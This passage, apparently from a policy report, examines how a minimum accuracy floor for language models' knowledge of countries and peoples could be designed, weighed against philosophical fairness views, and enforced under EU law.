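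### Looking facts up in official tables

Retrieval avoids the threshold because a table stores the figure for Tuvalu as reliably as the figure for the United States. Adding an entity means adding a row, and a new figure is available as soon as someone enters it. For the statistics on which models do worst, a developer could connect its product to the tables of national statistical offices and international agencies.

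Such a system must complete four steps: recognise that the question calls for a lookup, match the name to the right entity, choose the right statistic and year, and report the figure correctly. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the answer is right only 81% of the time, barely above a floor of 80%. Matching is likely to be weakest for the entities that need most help. The system could match "Guinea" to the wrong one of several countries, and a question in Hausa may use a name that an English-language table doesn't contain. The identifiers and alternative names on the guarantee's list would help with matching.

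Models can also fail to recognise when they need to look something up. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) let small models decide whether to search Wikipedia. On three tests, an ordinary model searched on 34% to 41% of questions and answered the rest from memory. A system that chooses badly may rely on memory for the countries it remembers worst. A guarantee based on retrieval should therefore require a lookup for every question that a covered table can answer, even when the model is confident.

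### Models trained to know no entities

Cohen and colleagues tried to stop their models from learning about any entities, whereas the remedies above teach a model more about rare ones. A program replaced each name in the training text with a placeholder, such as a tag for a person followed by a number, and used the same placeholder for that name throughout a document. When someone asks a question, the program masks the names in the question and in any retrieved passages, the model answers using the placeholders, and the program puts the real names back. For each of these models, they also trained an ordinary one of the same design on the original text.

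As intended, the knowledgeless models remembered very little. With 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text, the knowledgeless model correctly answered 2% of the questions on a test of factual recall, compared with 27% for the ordinary model. When both models were given passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia, the knowledgeless model did better than the ordinary one, scoring 45% to 36% on one set of questions and 63% to 53% on another. It also declined to answer more often, 19% of the time compared with 11% on the first set, for example.

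A model with no memories of France or Haiti is attractive for a guarantee because it can't override an official figure with what it remembers, and how well it answers should depend mainly on the passage it receives. But finding the right passage matters more than the choice of model. The model without memories scored 89 when the search found the right passage and 63 when it didn't, while the ordinary model scored 86 and 54. Missing the passage lowered each model's score by more than 25 points, whereas the two models differed by at most 9. If the search finds good pages about France more often than about Haiti, a model without memories will still answer better about France.

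The masking program also missed 10–13% of names in the training text, and Cohen and colleagues say these are more likely to be rare. It gives different placeholders to different names for the same thing, so a model asked about Eswatini could fail to connect it with a passage about Swaziland. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each model further for every test, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold in a leading commercial model.

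### What a guarantee by retrieval covers

A developer that relies on lookup can reasonably promise to answer direct questions correctly, in specified languages, about facts in specified tables that the product can access. For official statistics, this may be the only promise the developer can afford to keep. It is also relatively easy to audit, because an auditor can compare each answer with the table and, if the two differ, see which step failed.

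Many facts fall outside that promise because nobody has put them in a table. A Yorùbá festival, the history of a district in Lagos and the reputation of a local poet are known mostly from prose, and little has been written online about some places. Searching ordinary web pages can find only some of these facts.

Lookup also doesn't cover what a model generates about an entity without being asked. Someone who wants ideas for a holiday in Africa hasn't named Bangui, so nothing triggers a search for it. The same applies to a story with a Syrian character or a summary of world events, where the model draws on knowledge stored in its parameters. Calderon and colleagues similarly argue that stored knowledge remains essential for fluency, speed and connecting one subject with another. A model that has to look up whether Chad is landlocked may not mention it when someone asks why imports there are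 expensive.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the product, not the model inside it. Search engines and other software may use the model's embeddings directly, and a table does not make two countries easier to tell apart in those embeddings. An organisation that runs a downloaded open-weight model offline also gets no protection, and it may well be a clinic or school in one of the places the guarantee was written for. For these users, a developer that meets its floor by retrieval should also publish the model's scores without retrieval, even if it guarantees nothing about them.

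## Weighing a floor against other fairness goals

Raising a model's weakest scores takes training text, model capacity or money that could have improved something else. Zhou and colleagues saw this on a small scale when extra training on 20 countries lowered accuracy on the rest. A floor sets the minimum each entity is owed, but it doesn't settle how to use any resources left over, or whether a developer may lower accuracy for one country to raise it for another. Philosophers have long debated the same questions about people's welfare, and their main positions would lead a developer to build different models.

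### Equality, priority and the worst-off

People who value equality for its own sake think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture first given in 1991, distinguishes this view from another that people easily confuse with it. The lecture uses a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. If the family moves to a suburb, the healthy child's welfare is 25 and the other child's is 9. If it moves to a city where the second child can get special treatment, the figures are 20 and 10.

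Choosing the city gives the healthy child five fewer units and the other child one more. Someone might choose it because it narrows the gap from 16 to 10. Someone else might not care about the gap, but think that a benefit matters more when it goes to a person who is badly off. Parfit calls this the Priority View.

Suppose the family could also move to a third place, not in the lecture, that left both children at 9. The gap would disappear, though nobody would be better off than in the suburb. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that this move is in one respect an improvement. The objection doesn't apply to the Priority View, on which nothing about the move is good.

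Few people care only about equality. Parfit compares a world in which everyone has a welfare level of 150 with one in which half are at 199 and half at 200. Most people who value equality would choose the second world, because its people are much better off and only slightly unequal. They would choose the first if the second instead had half at 101 and half at 200. Parfit says that between these extremes there is no principled way to weigh equality against total welfare, and a person can only claim that a particular choice seems right.

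John Rawls's rule for the worst-off, often called maximin, avoids weighing a floor against other fairness goals. It selects the arrangement in which the least advantaged do best, however much those above them lose. Rawls intended it for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a commercial product is a considerable stretch, but it gives a developer the clear goal of raising the lowest score as far as possible.

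### Having enough

A floor is closest to a fourth position, sufficiency, which Harry Frankfurt defended in 1987. He held that what matters is whether each person has enough. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* recounts that he attributed harms that others blame on inequality to an absolute lack of resources. On this view, the problem with a model that gets most questions about Chad wrong is that its accuracy on Chad is too low, and this would be just as serious if the model were equally inaccurate about France.

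In *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Farrelly (2007) summarises the best-known criticism of sufficiency, by the philosopher Paula Casal. Casal divides sufficiency into a positive thesis, that it is important for people to live above some threshold, and a negative thesis, that certain further concerns about distribution don't matter. She objects to the negative thesis because even if everyone has enough, it doesn't follow that the distribution of everything else is irrelevant.

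Suppose the floor is 80%, and a model scores 82% for half the countries and 95% for the others. The developer can raise either half by three points, but not both. According to the negative thesis, equality and priority give the developer no reason to prefer one half to the other. A floor alone can't explain why most people would probably want the developer to help the half at 82%.

Defenders of sufficiency have replied in several ways. In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, Benbaji accepts the consequence and argues that most comparisons between people have no significance. Benbaji even denies that the worse-off of two people below the threshold should get some priority. This is hard to accept for a guarantee, because with a floor of 80%, a country at 30% and a country at 75% would have equally urgent claims, although the model is nearly useless for the first and only slightly unreliable for the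 second.

A more modest reply, associated with Liam Shields, replaces the negative thesis with a shift thesis, the claim that the reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough but don't disappear. Timmer (2021) notes that both defenders and critics define sufficiency as some combination of two out of three theses, so a defender can drop one and still hold a recognisable version of the view. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields as agnostic about inequality above the threshold rather than indifferent to it, and suggests that there may be practical reasons to deal with insufficiency first. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* discusses adding more thresholds or an upper limit. A second, higher floor for later versions of a model seems sensible, but a cap on what a model may know about France seems sensible only if it frees resources for another country.

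The agnostic version fits a representational guarantee best. A guarantee sets out what a developer owes every covered entity, and it needs only the positive thesis. The developer may still favour weaker countries above the floor. Casal similarly concludes, in Farrelly's summary, that sufficiency in general can supplement equality and priority but not replace them.

Another practical weakness of sufficiency is that the easiest way to maximise the number of people who have enough is to help those just below the threshold. In the African test described earlier, Claude Opus 5 ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. With a floor of 60%, a developer judged by the number of countries that pass would raise Morocco's score by the missing 1.6 points and leave Chad until last. A guarantee that requires every country to pass eventually removes this incentive, but not while repairs are under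 way. Developers should therefore publish how far each country is below the floor as well as how many countries pass.

The opposite danger is that, if getting entities over the floor always comes first, a developer could spend its whole budget on a few very difficult cases, such as places with almost no written record. The obligation therefore needs some limit. For example, it could cover only documented facts.

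### How fairness methods level down

In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued that machine learning researchers often level down without intending to, achieving equality by making a system worse. *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, a later paper by Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), including Mittelstadt and Russell, gives the example of cancer detection. A hospital that requires its system to detect the same share of cancers in every group will often detect fewer in some groups than before.

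The usual methods look for the classifier with the highest overall accuracy among those that treat the groups equally. This allows the groups' scores to meet somewhere in the middle. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes all three critics, describes levelling down as an artifact of trying to maximise accuracy. It also reports how several equality rules affect accuracy on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Requiring similar recall (the share of actual reoffenders that the system identifies) across three racial groups narrowed the average gap in recall from 15.1 to 10.5 percentage points and reduced overall accuracy from 66.1% to 61.2%. Requiring similar accuracy instead halved a gap of only 1.3 points and slightly raised overall accuracy. One of the groups had only 350 people in the test data, so the gaps are uncertain, but the effect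 on overall accuracy depends on which measure the rule equalises.

In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) study in theory who loses under three common equality rules. They analyse the best possible classifier, which removes any effect of limited data or poor training, and first assume that it can see each person's group. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and its customers form two equally large groups. Requiring similar approval rates might raise the cutoff to 60% for the group with more approvals and lower it to 40% for the other. Yang and colleagues prove that in this setting the cutoffs always move in opposite directions, so the worse-off group never loses approvals and the better-off group never gains any.

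That protection disappears if the classifier has no access to group membership. The bank might set a stricter standard for applicants from prosperous districts, which would also exclude members of the worse-off group who live there. Yang and colleagues show that either group can then gain or lose, and both can lose together. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, likewise argue that popular fairness constraints often harm marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

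These results concern yes-or-no decisions, so they apply only loosely to a language model's knowledge. Still, whether a developer can see the groups it affects seems to matter here too. A developer that adds text about named countries and tests the model on each one knows which countries it is helping. One that only rebalances its training text by language or type of website is more like the bank that can't see the groups, and it could make the model worse for a country it meant to help.

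### Minimum rate constraints

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell's alternative is to give every group a minimum standard and otherwise make the system as accurate as possible. Goethals and colleagues write it as

minimise the average loss, subject to H(g) ≤ h for every group g

where H(g) is the rate of some harm in group g, such as missed cancers, and h is the highest acceptable rate. If the harm is a wrong answer about a country, H is 1 minus accuracy, and a limit of h = 20% is the same as a floor of 80%. The guarantee set out earlier is therefore a minimum rate constraint with entities in place of groups of people.

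The obvious difficulty is choosing h. In hospitals, doctors and data scientists already agree on an acceptable detection rate for a screening programme as a whole. Goethals and colleagues suggest using the same process to set a limit for each group.

Delaney and colleagues demonstrated a closely related method on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records from 1994. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided people by sex and actual income bracket, and measured accuracy in each group. (The formula they print instead measures how often each prediction is right, but their description and the method they compare against both use the actual bracket.) The table shows results on data they held back from training.

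| Method | Accuracy in the worst group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| An existing method for helping the worst group | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| OxonFair | 80.5% | 84.6% |

The OxonFair software raised the lowest group accuracy by 20.9 points and lowered overall accuracy by 2.0 points. This is a good trade by almost any standard except average accuracy. But at least one other group must have done worse, because the average fell even though the worst group improved. The software was raising the lowest score as far as it could, as maximin requires. A fixed floor of, say, 70% would have been less demanding and should have lowered overall accuracy by no more than 2.0 points.

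The difference between a floor and maximin grows when resources are limited. Goethals and colleagues prove that if the amount of some resource is fixed, such as follow-up appointments, helping the worst-off group as much as possible makes all groups equally well off. As long as any group is better off than the worst-off group, moving some of its appointments to that group raises the minimum, so transfers stop only when all groups are equal. With a floor, transfers stop earlier, once every group has reached it.

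The proof assumes that extra resources always help the group that receives them, but extra training text does not always help a language model learn facts. Gu and colleagues found that a model learns almost none of a set of facts until they become frequent enough in its training text. Suppose a developer has enough text to get 100 of 193 countries over that threshold. If the developer divides the text equally, the model may learn almost nothing about any of them. In that case, a measure of equality would record a perfect result, while a floor would much more accurately record 193 failures.

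### Three groups of countries

An invented example shows how much the four aims differ. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 90% for one group of countries, 75% for a second and 50% for a third, with the same number of countries in each group. The developer can leave the model as it is or retrain it in one of three ways.

| Choice | Accuracy by group | Mean | Gap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 90, 75, 50 | 71.7 | 40 | 50 |
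| Level | 60, 60, 60 | 60.0 | 0 | 60 |
| Narrow | 74, 70, 68 | 70.7 | 6 | 68 |
| Lift | 86, 72, 60 | 72.7 | 26 | 60 |

Someone who cares only about equality picks Level, because it has no gap. Someone who follows maximin picks Narrow, because it has the highest minimum. Someone who wants the most correct answers, counting every country equally, picks Lift.

Priority to the worse-off favours Narrow or Lift, depending on how strong the priority is. Moving from Lift to Narrow raises the weakest group by 8 points and lowers the other two by a combined 14. Narrow is better only if a point for the weakest group counts for more than 1.75 times as much as a point for the others. Most people probably give some extra weight to the weakest group, but few could say whether theirs is above or below 1.75. Someone who values both equality and accuracy has much the same difficulty, although Narrow is attractive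 because it leaves a gap of only 6 points while lowering the mean by 2.

Sufficiency doesn't settle the choice either, because all three ways of retraining the model meet a floor of 60%. Under Level, the strongest group scores 26 points lower than under Lift and the middle group 12 points lower, while the weakest group scores the same. A developer could still choose Level and truthfully announce that the model meets the guarantee for every country and treats them all alike.

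A higher floor would rule out Level in this case, but any floor allows a developer to lower every score to it. Developers may even have a commercial reason to do so, since a smaller, cheaper model that barely passes everywhere complies just as well as a better one.

### A rule against levelling down

The guarantee therefore needs a second rule. Delaney and colleagues warn of the same problem in their software, which may lower some groups' recall to improve accuracy if its only constraint is to keep every group's recall above 60%. They offer an optional setting that stops the share of positive decisions from falling, which prevents levelling down in most cases.

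The equivalent rule for a language model would forbid any model update that lowers a covered entity's score. This is too strict, because it would prohibit all three ways of retraining the model in the example, including Lift, which raises the weakest group by 10 points and lowers the others by 4 and 3. It would also count every random dip as a violation.

Another rule would prohibit a choice only if some available alternative were better for at least one group and worse for none. This rules out Level, because both Narrow and Lift are better for some groups and no worse for any. It is probably the fairest rule in principle, but an auditor can't apply it without knowing what else the developer could have built.

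A limit on losses is easier to check. Suppose no entity may lose more than five points compared with a named earlier version. Lift complies, but Level and Narrow do not. The earlier version has to stay the same through several updates, or a country could lose five points in each update without breaking the limit. The limit also has to allow for chance, because with 120 questions per country, a score can easily move by three points even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

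This rule conflicts with maximin because it prohibits Narrow, the choice that maximin recommends. It also protects countries that already do well, whose lead may come only from the amount of English text about them. Someone committed to maximin could reasonably object that the rule entrenches the inequality that prompted the proposal. A compromise would allow larger losses for entities far above the floor if the developer shows that those losses were needed to bring others up to it. In the example, the weakest group reaches 60% under Lift without a large loss to anyone, so the developer couldn't justify Narrow in this way unless the floor were above 60%.

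Levelling down has one respectable defence, which applies to positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much of them other people have. According to *Priority and Position*, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift have argued that even someone who cares only about priority can support levelling down for these goods. Accuracy isn't normally positional. Someone in N'Djamena who needs Chad's vaccination rate gains nothing if the model becomes less accurate about France. Attention is different, because a chatbot that recommends ten African cities can add Bangui only by dropping another. A rule against losses should therefore cover accuracy but not how often a model mentions each place.

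### Fairness to entities and fairness to users

The example counts each group of countries equally, but people ask about some groups more than others. If 80% of questions concern the strongest group, 15% the middle group and 5% the weakest, the present model answers 85.8% of questions correctly. It would answer 82.6% correctly under Lift, 73.1% under Narrow and 60% under Level. By this measure, every way of meeting the floor makes the average user worse off, so the developer should leave the model alone.

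The philosophical arguments seem at first to support the users. Parfit writes about how well off people are, and a country has no welfare apart from that of people. A model's error about the Yangtze doesn't harm the river. So treating entities fairly can matter only because of what it does for someone.

But the average doesn't show how accuracy differs between users who ask about different countries. A resident of a country in the weakest group might ask about that group 70% of the time and about the strongest group 30% of the time. The present model would answer this person correctly 62% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who asks only about the strongest group. Lift would change these figures to 67.8% and 86%. Anyone who gives priority to the worse-off user therefore has a reason to accept the lower average, and a floor for entities is a practical way to help that user. The alternative,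 a floor for each group of users, would require the developer to know where people live and what they need.

A model that gives a foreign employer or journalist a false account of Haiti can harm Haitians who have never used it. A measure based on users' questions counts this as an error affecting the employer but omits the harm to Haitians. This is the best reason to keep a standard for entities even if user data were perfect.

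The conflict may also be smaller than it is in the invented numbers. Goethals and colleagues show that when a system shifts a fixed number of positive decisions between groups, the loss in overall accuracy can't exceed the smallest group's share of the data, because a small group can take only a limited number of decisions from the others. That bound doesn't apply directly to a model's knowledge, but the earlier storage estimates support a similar conclusion, since facts about 193 countries would take up very little of a large model. Users who ask about France would probably not notice the loss if the list were short, but they might if it included millions of entities.

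### Equal countries and equal people

India has about 140,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, but each has one place on the UN list. A developer that spends the same effort on both treats countries equally but people very unequally. Weighting countries by population would treat people equally, but almost no effort would go to Tuvalu.

Parfit distinguishes between people who think inequality is bad wherever it occurs and people who object to it only as an injustice, when someone responsible for distributing something gives unequal shares without a good reason. On the second view, equal shares are the natural default for things that are easy to divide, partly because unequal shares suggest favouritism. A developer choosing training text has roughly this responsibility. It decides whether to add text about Tuvalu, even though it didn't decide how much the world writes about the country. Under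 this view, it is not an injustice if a model lacks a fact that nobody has recorded, which is another reason for the floor to cover only documented facts.

The floor creates little conflict between the two kinds of equality. A Tuvaluan and an Indian should each get a model that answers at least 80% of questions about their country correctly, and meeting that standard for one doesn't normally prevent meeting it for the other. The two kinds of equality conflict when a developer can repair only some of the failures. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, should then come before Tuvalu, unless Tuvalu's score is much worse or much easier to raise. Population is a reasonable guide to the order of repairs, though not to which countries belong on the list.

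Treating countries equally also creates a subtler inequality between people, because countries differ so much in population. India's single score averages over more than a billion people, so a model could pass while knowing little about Bihar, a state of well over 100 million. Tuvalu's score covers about 10,000 people, so each Tuvaluan gets far more detailed protection than each Bihari. The combined list proposed earlier partly corrects this by adding every place with at least 100,000 people, including several hundred Indian cities. This gives large countries more entries without removing any from small ones. The European Parliament allocates seats by a similar compromise, under which Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta but 16 times as many members.

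### Privacy and disputed facts

Excluding private individuals from the list doesn't remove every conflict with privacy, because facts about a small community can identify its members. If a single village had two recorded cases of a disease, many residents would know whose they were. Statistical offices often withhold such figures for this reason. Some indigenous peoples also restrict who may learn about certain ceremonies or the location of sacred sites. If a test didn't exclude such information, a model that knew more of it would score higher, and the people concerned would be worse off.

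A floor is easier to reconcile with privacy than maximin or equality is, because once a model answers 80% of suitable questions about a people, the guarantee doesn't require it to learn the rest. Questions about facts that a community keeps to itself shouldn't count as suitable, because a model would lose marks for rightly declining to answer them. The keeper of the register of questions should leave them out before testing, preferably on the community's advice, but should keep questions about facts that merely embarrass the community's leaders.

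Neutrality creates a different conflict, because the easiest way to stay neutral is to say less. A developer worried about a territorial dispute might train its model to decline questions that mention the territory. The model would then give less information about disputed places than about others, and it would refuse a resident's question about a hospital just as it would a question about sovereignty. Refusals don't count as right answers, so this policy would make a floor harder to meet.

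Limiting the floor to undisputed facts, as proposed earlier, lets a model meet it without taking a side. Many facts about the Falkland Islands still qualify. Britain governs them and Argentina claims them as the Islas Malvinas, which is true whatever one thinks of the claim. Their population is about 3,500. Britain calls the capital Stanley and Argentina calls it Puerto Argentino. A register can include all of these facts if either name for the capital is accepted and its questions cover who governs the islands, not who should. A separate check could cover whether the model describes both positions on rightful ownership.

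The keeper should treat a question as disputed only when there is evidence of real disagreement among independent sources. Otherwise, a government could weaken the floor by objecting to inconvenient facts. For example, a party to a war could have a question about a well-documented massacre removed just by denying the massacre, and the guarantee would then give the least protection to the people least able to answer back. The keeper should accept that this requirement will sometimes look partisan to the side that has less evidence.

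### If search closes the gap

Someone could accept all of these aims and still argue that a floor is unnecessary. If a chatbot looks up its answers and does equally well on Haiti and France, its parameters' contents make no difference to the person asking. The developer should pay for good access to official tables rather than fill the training text with facts that will soon be out of date. On this argument, the inequality that Zhou and colleagues measured was a problem with models of BERT's generation, and better search will solve it without a guarantee.

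The argument is strong against a floor for a model's recall of official statistics, but weaker against floors in general. If search closes the gap, a developer can easily promise a floor for the product, and an audit will confirm it. The promise still has value because a company can limit searches on free accounts or switch to a cheaper search provider, and answers about the countries with the fewest good web pages would probably get worse first. If search doesn't close the gap, as the regional differences in fact-checking suggest, the audit will show that.

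Search also doesn't help when nobody asks about the entity by name, as in stories and travel recommendations. Neither does a floor on factual questions, so these cases are a reason to run further tests as well as a reason not to rely on search.

The remaining part of the objection is the cost of auditing. Testing 193 countries could take more than 50,000 questions for each subject and language, and the money spent on this could pay for better tables instead. If a product has passed comfortably with search on, the auditor could reasonably test a small random sample of countries after each update and repeat the full audit only if the product fails on one of them.

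## Who could give and enforce a guarantee

As of late 2026, no developer, standards body or legislature appears to have adopted a minimum standard for how well a language model represents countries, peoples or other entities. Zhou and colleagues addressed their proposal to the research community, which can design a guarantee but can't enforce one. The table gives a plausible arrangement for each body that might be able to enforce one.

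| Guarantor | What it can bind | Who pays | Who audits | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own models | The developer | The developer, with outsiders repeating the test | Publication and repair |
| Public buyer | The product it buys | Taxpayers, through the price | The buyer or a tester it hires | Withheld payment or a cancelled contract |
| Standards body | Developers that choose to adopt the standard | Developers, through fees | A certifier | Loss of the certificate |
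| Regulator | Every provider in its market | Developers and taxpayers | The regulator or an independent auditor | An order, a fine or a ban |
| Country with its own model or data | Its own model only | Taxpayers | Local universities or an audit office | Whatever its government has promised |

### Promises, contracts and standards

Only a developer can both give the guarantee and change the model to keep it. Large developers already publish test results with each major model, and they could add scores for each covered entity. Publishing scores doesn't commit a developer to anything, but it lets outsiders see whether a new version is worse than the last one on, for example, Chad. Advertising a minimum standard is riskier for the developer, because many countries prohibit misleading advertising and a consumer agency could act on a false claim. The main weakness of a voluntary guarantee is that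 the developer can drop it with its next model.

A public buyer can make a minimum standard binding through a contract, without any new law. Suppose Nigeria's health ministry buys a chatbot for its clinics. It could require 80% accuracy on Nigerian health statistics in English and Hausa, hire a university to test each update, and withhold part of the fee if the model fails. The contract would protect patients elsewhere only if the supplier sold everyone the same model. Bargaining power also depends on wealth, so contracts would do least for the countries that models represent worst, unless several of them bought together. Governments also often keep such contracts confidential, which prevents other buyers from copying the terms.

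A standards body can't compel anyone, but it can settle the list, the questions and the pass mark once, so that buyers and regulators don't each have to. A certifier that depends on developers for its fees has a reason to be lenient. The standards body could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the certifiers itself.

A country could also build its own model, but NaijaFacts showed with two adapted models that a local model doesn't necessarily know more about the country. Many Nigerians, and nearly all foreigners asking about Nigeria, would presumably keep using American or Chinese models. Supplying data is cheaper and can reach every developer. The agencies behind Nigeria's health survey could republish its PDF tables as short sentences and open data files, with a licence that permits training. No developer would have to use them, so publishing them would contribute to a guarantee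 but wouldn't be enough on its own.

### Accuracy rights in EU data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest existing law to a representational guarantee. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances. Article 16 gives them a right to rectification, which includes having incomplete data completed. This right is the closest to a minimum standard because it can require an organisation to hold more information about someone.

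Rights under the GDPR belong only to living individuals. A named Haitian whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime can complain, but nobody has a claim under the GDPR if the chatbot says something false about Haitians in general. The GDPR therefore covers the private individuals whom a guarantee should leave out, but not the countries and peoples that a guarantee should protect.

Even for individuals, enforcement has been slow. In 2024 a taskforce of European data protection authorities said that OpenAI's transparency efforts helped users avoid misreading ChatGPT but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. That April, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian authority about inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT. According to noyb's *C078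 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority concluded that it could not decide the case alone, and in January 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows the complaint still pending after two years and five months.

The best-known complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. In March 2025, noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asked the Norwegian authority to act under Article 5(1)(d). The group wants OpenAI ordered to delete the output and retrain the model to stop such errors. This case has also moved to Ireland, and noyb lists it as pending after a year and eight months. It is also unsettled whether every invented statement about an identifiable person counts as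 personal data. Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), suggest that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

Italy's authority did reach a final decision against OpenAI, fining it €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The court held that Italy no longer had the power to issue the decision because Ireland had become responsible for OpenAI nine months before it (PPC Land, 2026). The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. A ruling on that question would have had little bearing on accuracy, since the violations that PPC Land lists concern a data breach, the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and an awareness campaign.

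The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine as the only final GDPR decision on the period of ChatGPT's launch. But it also credits regulators with results that didn't depend on fines. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year.

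An entity guarantee would probably follow the same pattern, with the threat of losing a market achieving more than a fine. That is a problem for small countries, because OpenAI had good reason to satisfy Italy but would lose little by leaving Chad. If a minimum standard were enforced the way the GDPR is, the Data Protection Commission in Dublin would decide whether a model represents Chad adequately, and accuracy may not be its priority. The observations on AI in its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on five years of supervision, have headings for transparency, legal basis, objections, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy.

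Data protection remedies can also work in the opposite direction from a floor, by removing information. A person falsely accused of murder may be content if the model says nothing about them, but for a country, silence would be another failure. The Decoder describes an OpenAI form for requesting data removal, though the company weighs each request against the public interest and doesn't promise that the information will disappear from ChatGPT's answers. In the Holmen case, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the false statements about him appear to have stopped, but that he and noyb fear the model may still contain them. A floor avoids this difficulty because it applies to answers, so an auditor wouldn't have to establish what remains in the parameters.

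### What the AI Act and the Digital Services Act add

Once its rules for high-risk systems start to apply, the EU's AI Act will require those systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that this requirement applies to a general-purpose model only when someone uses it in a high-risk field, such as education, employment or law enforcement. The paper overstates the gap by listing CV evaluation as an unregulated use, since the Act treats screening job applicants as high-risk. But it is right that the requirement doesn't apply when someone asks a chatbot about Haiti.

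The Act sets no accuracy figure even for high-risk systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues that choosing an acceptance threshold is central to the accuracy requirement, and asks whether a system should have to meet it for every relevant subgroup. A representational guarantee would similarly require a system to meet a threshold for every entity it covers. Standards written for the Act could therefore serve as a model for such a guarantee, if they set a threshold for each subgroup and not just for the average.

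The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already has more of what a guarantee would need. On 31 August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to the services that must follow the act's stricter rules, making it the first AI chatbot on the list, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). These services must assess the systemic risks they create, including risks to fundamental rights, and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. But the act sets no minimum standard for how models represent entities. Auditors check how a provider handles its risks, and errors about Chad would probably count only if they endangered people in the EU, for example by contributing to discrimination against Chadians who live there.

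### What developers disclose about training text

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers report the main datasets, the amount of text in very broad bands, its languages, and the web domains that supplied the most content, usually the top tenth. A reader might learn that a model's training text included Wikipedia and a large Nigerian newspaper, but not how often the text mentions Nigeria or how many passages give its fertility rate. Two developers could publish identical summaries even if one had discarded every statistical table while cleaning the text. The website of a small country's statistical office, the kind of source that matters most here, is unlikely to be in the top tenth of domains, so the summary would probably omit it.

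In 2022, Zhou and colleagues recommended that developers release training word frequencies, and argued that a model's users should be able to see how its training text is distributed across topics and entities. Open projects such as OLMo publish the text itself, so anyone can count how often a word or entity appears. The leading commercial developers generally publish neither the text nor the counts.

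This request is modest, since counts for 10,000 entities would fit in a small spreadsheet and reproduce none of the copyrighted text. A developer worried about revealing its data mix to competitors could round each count to the nearest power of ten, which would still distinguish an entity with 100 mentions from one with 100,000. The greater difficulty is that a name can appear without referring to the entity, as the examples of "Chad" and "Guinea" showed, so counting names can miscount entities.

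### How LMEnt traces facts to training text

*LMEnt* deals with that difficulty by attaching a Wikidata identifier to each mention of an entity in the English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens of text. Wikipedia's own links identify many first mentions. An entity-linking program uses the surrounding text to match other names, and a coreference program connects phrases such as "the team" with the names they stand for. In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, for example, "Buffalo" receives one identifier where it means the Buffalo Bills and another where it means the city.

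The developers then cut the text into 10.5 million passages, indexed them by identifier, and trained 12 small models on them, recording which passages each model saw at which step. A researcher can look up an entity, find the passages that mention it, and compare saved copies of the model from before and after it read them. As searches returned more passages, the precision of searches by identifier stayed at or above 97%, while the precision of case-insensitive searches for any of an entity's names fell to 27%.

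The number of passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer was the best predictor of a correct answer, better than page views or mentions of the subject or the answer alone. The result is a correlation from models with at most a billion parameters, but it suggests how to improve on the 2022 recommendation. A developer could report how many passages mention Chad together with its capital, its president or its main exports, which would reveal more than only reporting how often its text mentions Chad.

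Annotating Wikipedia took eight graphics processors five days. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 million processor-hours, or roughly $5 million at $2 an hour. A random 1% sample would cost about $50,000 and be enough for countries, but an entity with 100 mentions in the whole text would appear in the sample only about once. Ordinary web pages lack Wikipedia's links, but LMEnt reports that entity linking worked reasonably well without them.

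OpenAI has told at least one user that it has no such index. The user had asked for all personal data about them in its training text and complained when the answer fell short. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but could not find every passage about a particular person. An index of private individuals would create its own privacy risks, but one limited to countries, cities and languages would create far fewer. The lack of an index of people is therefore a poor excuse for not building one of places and languages.

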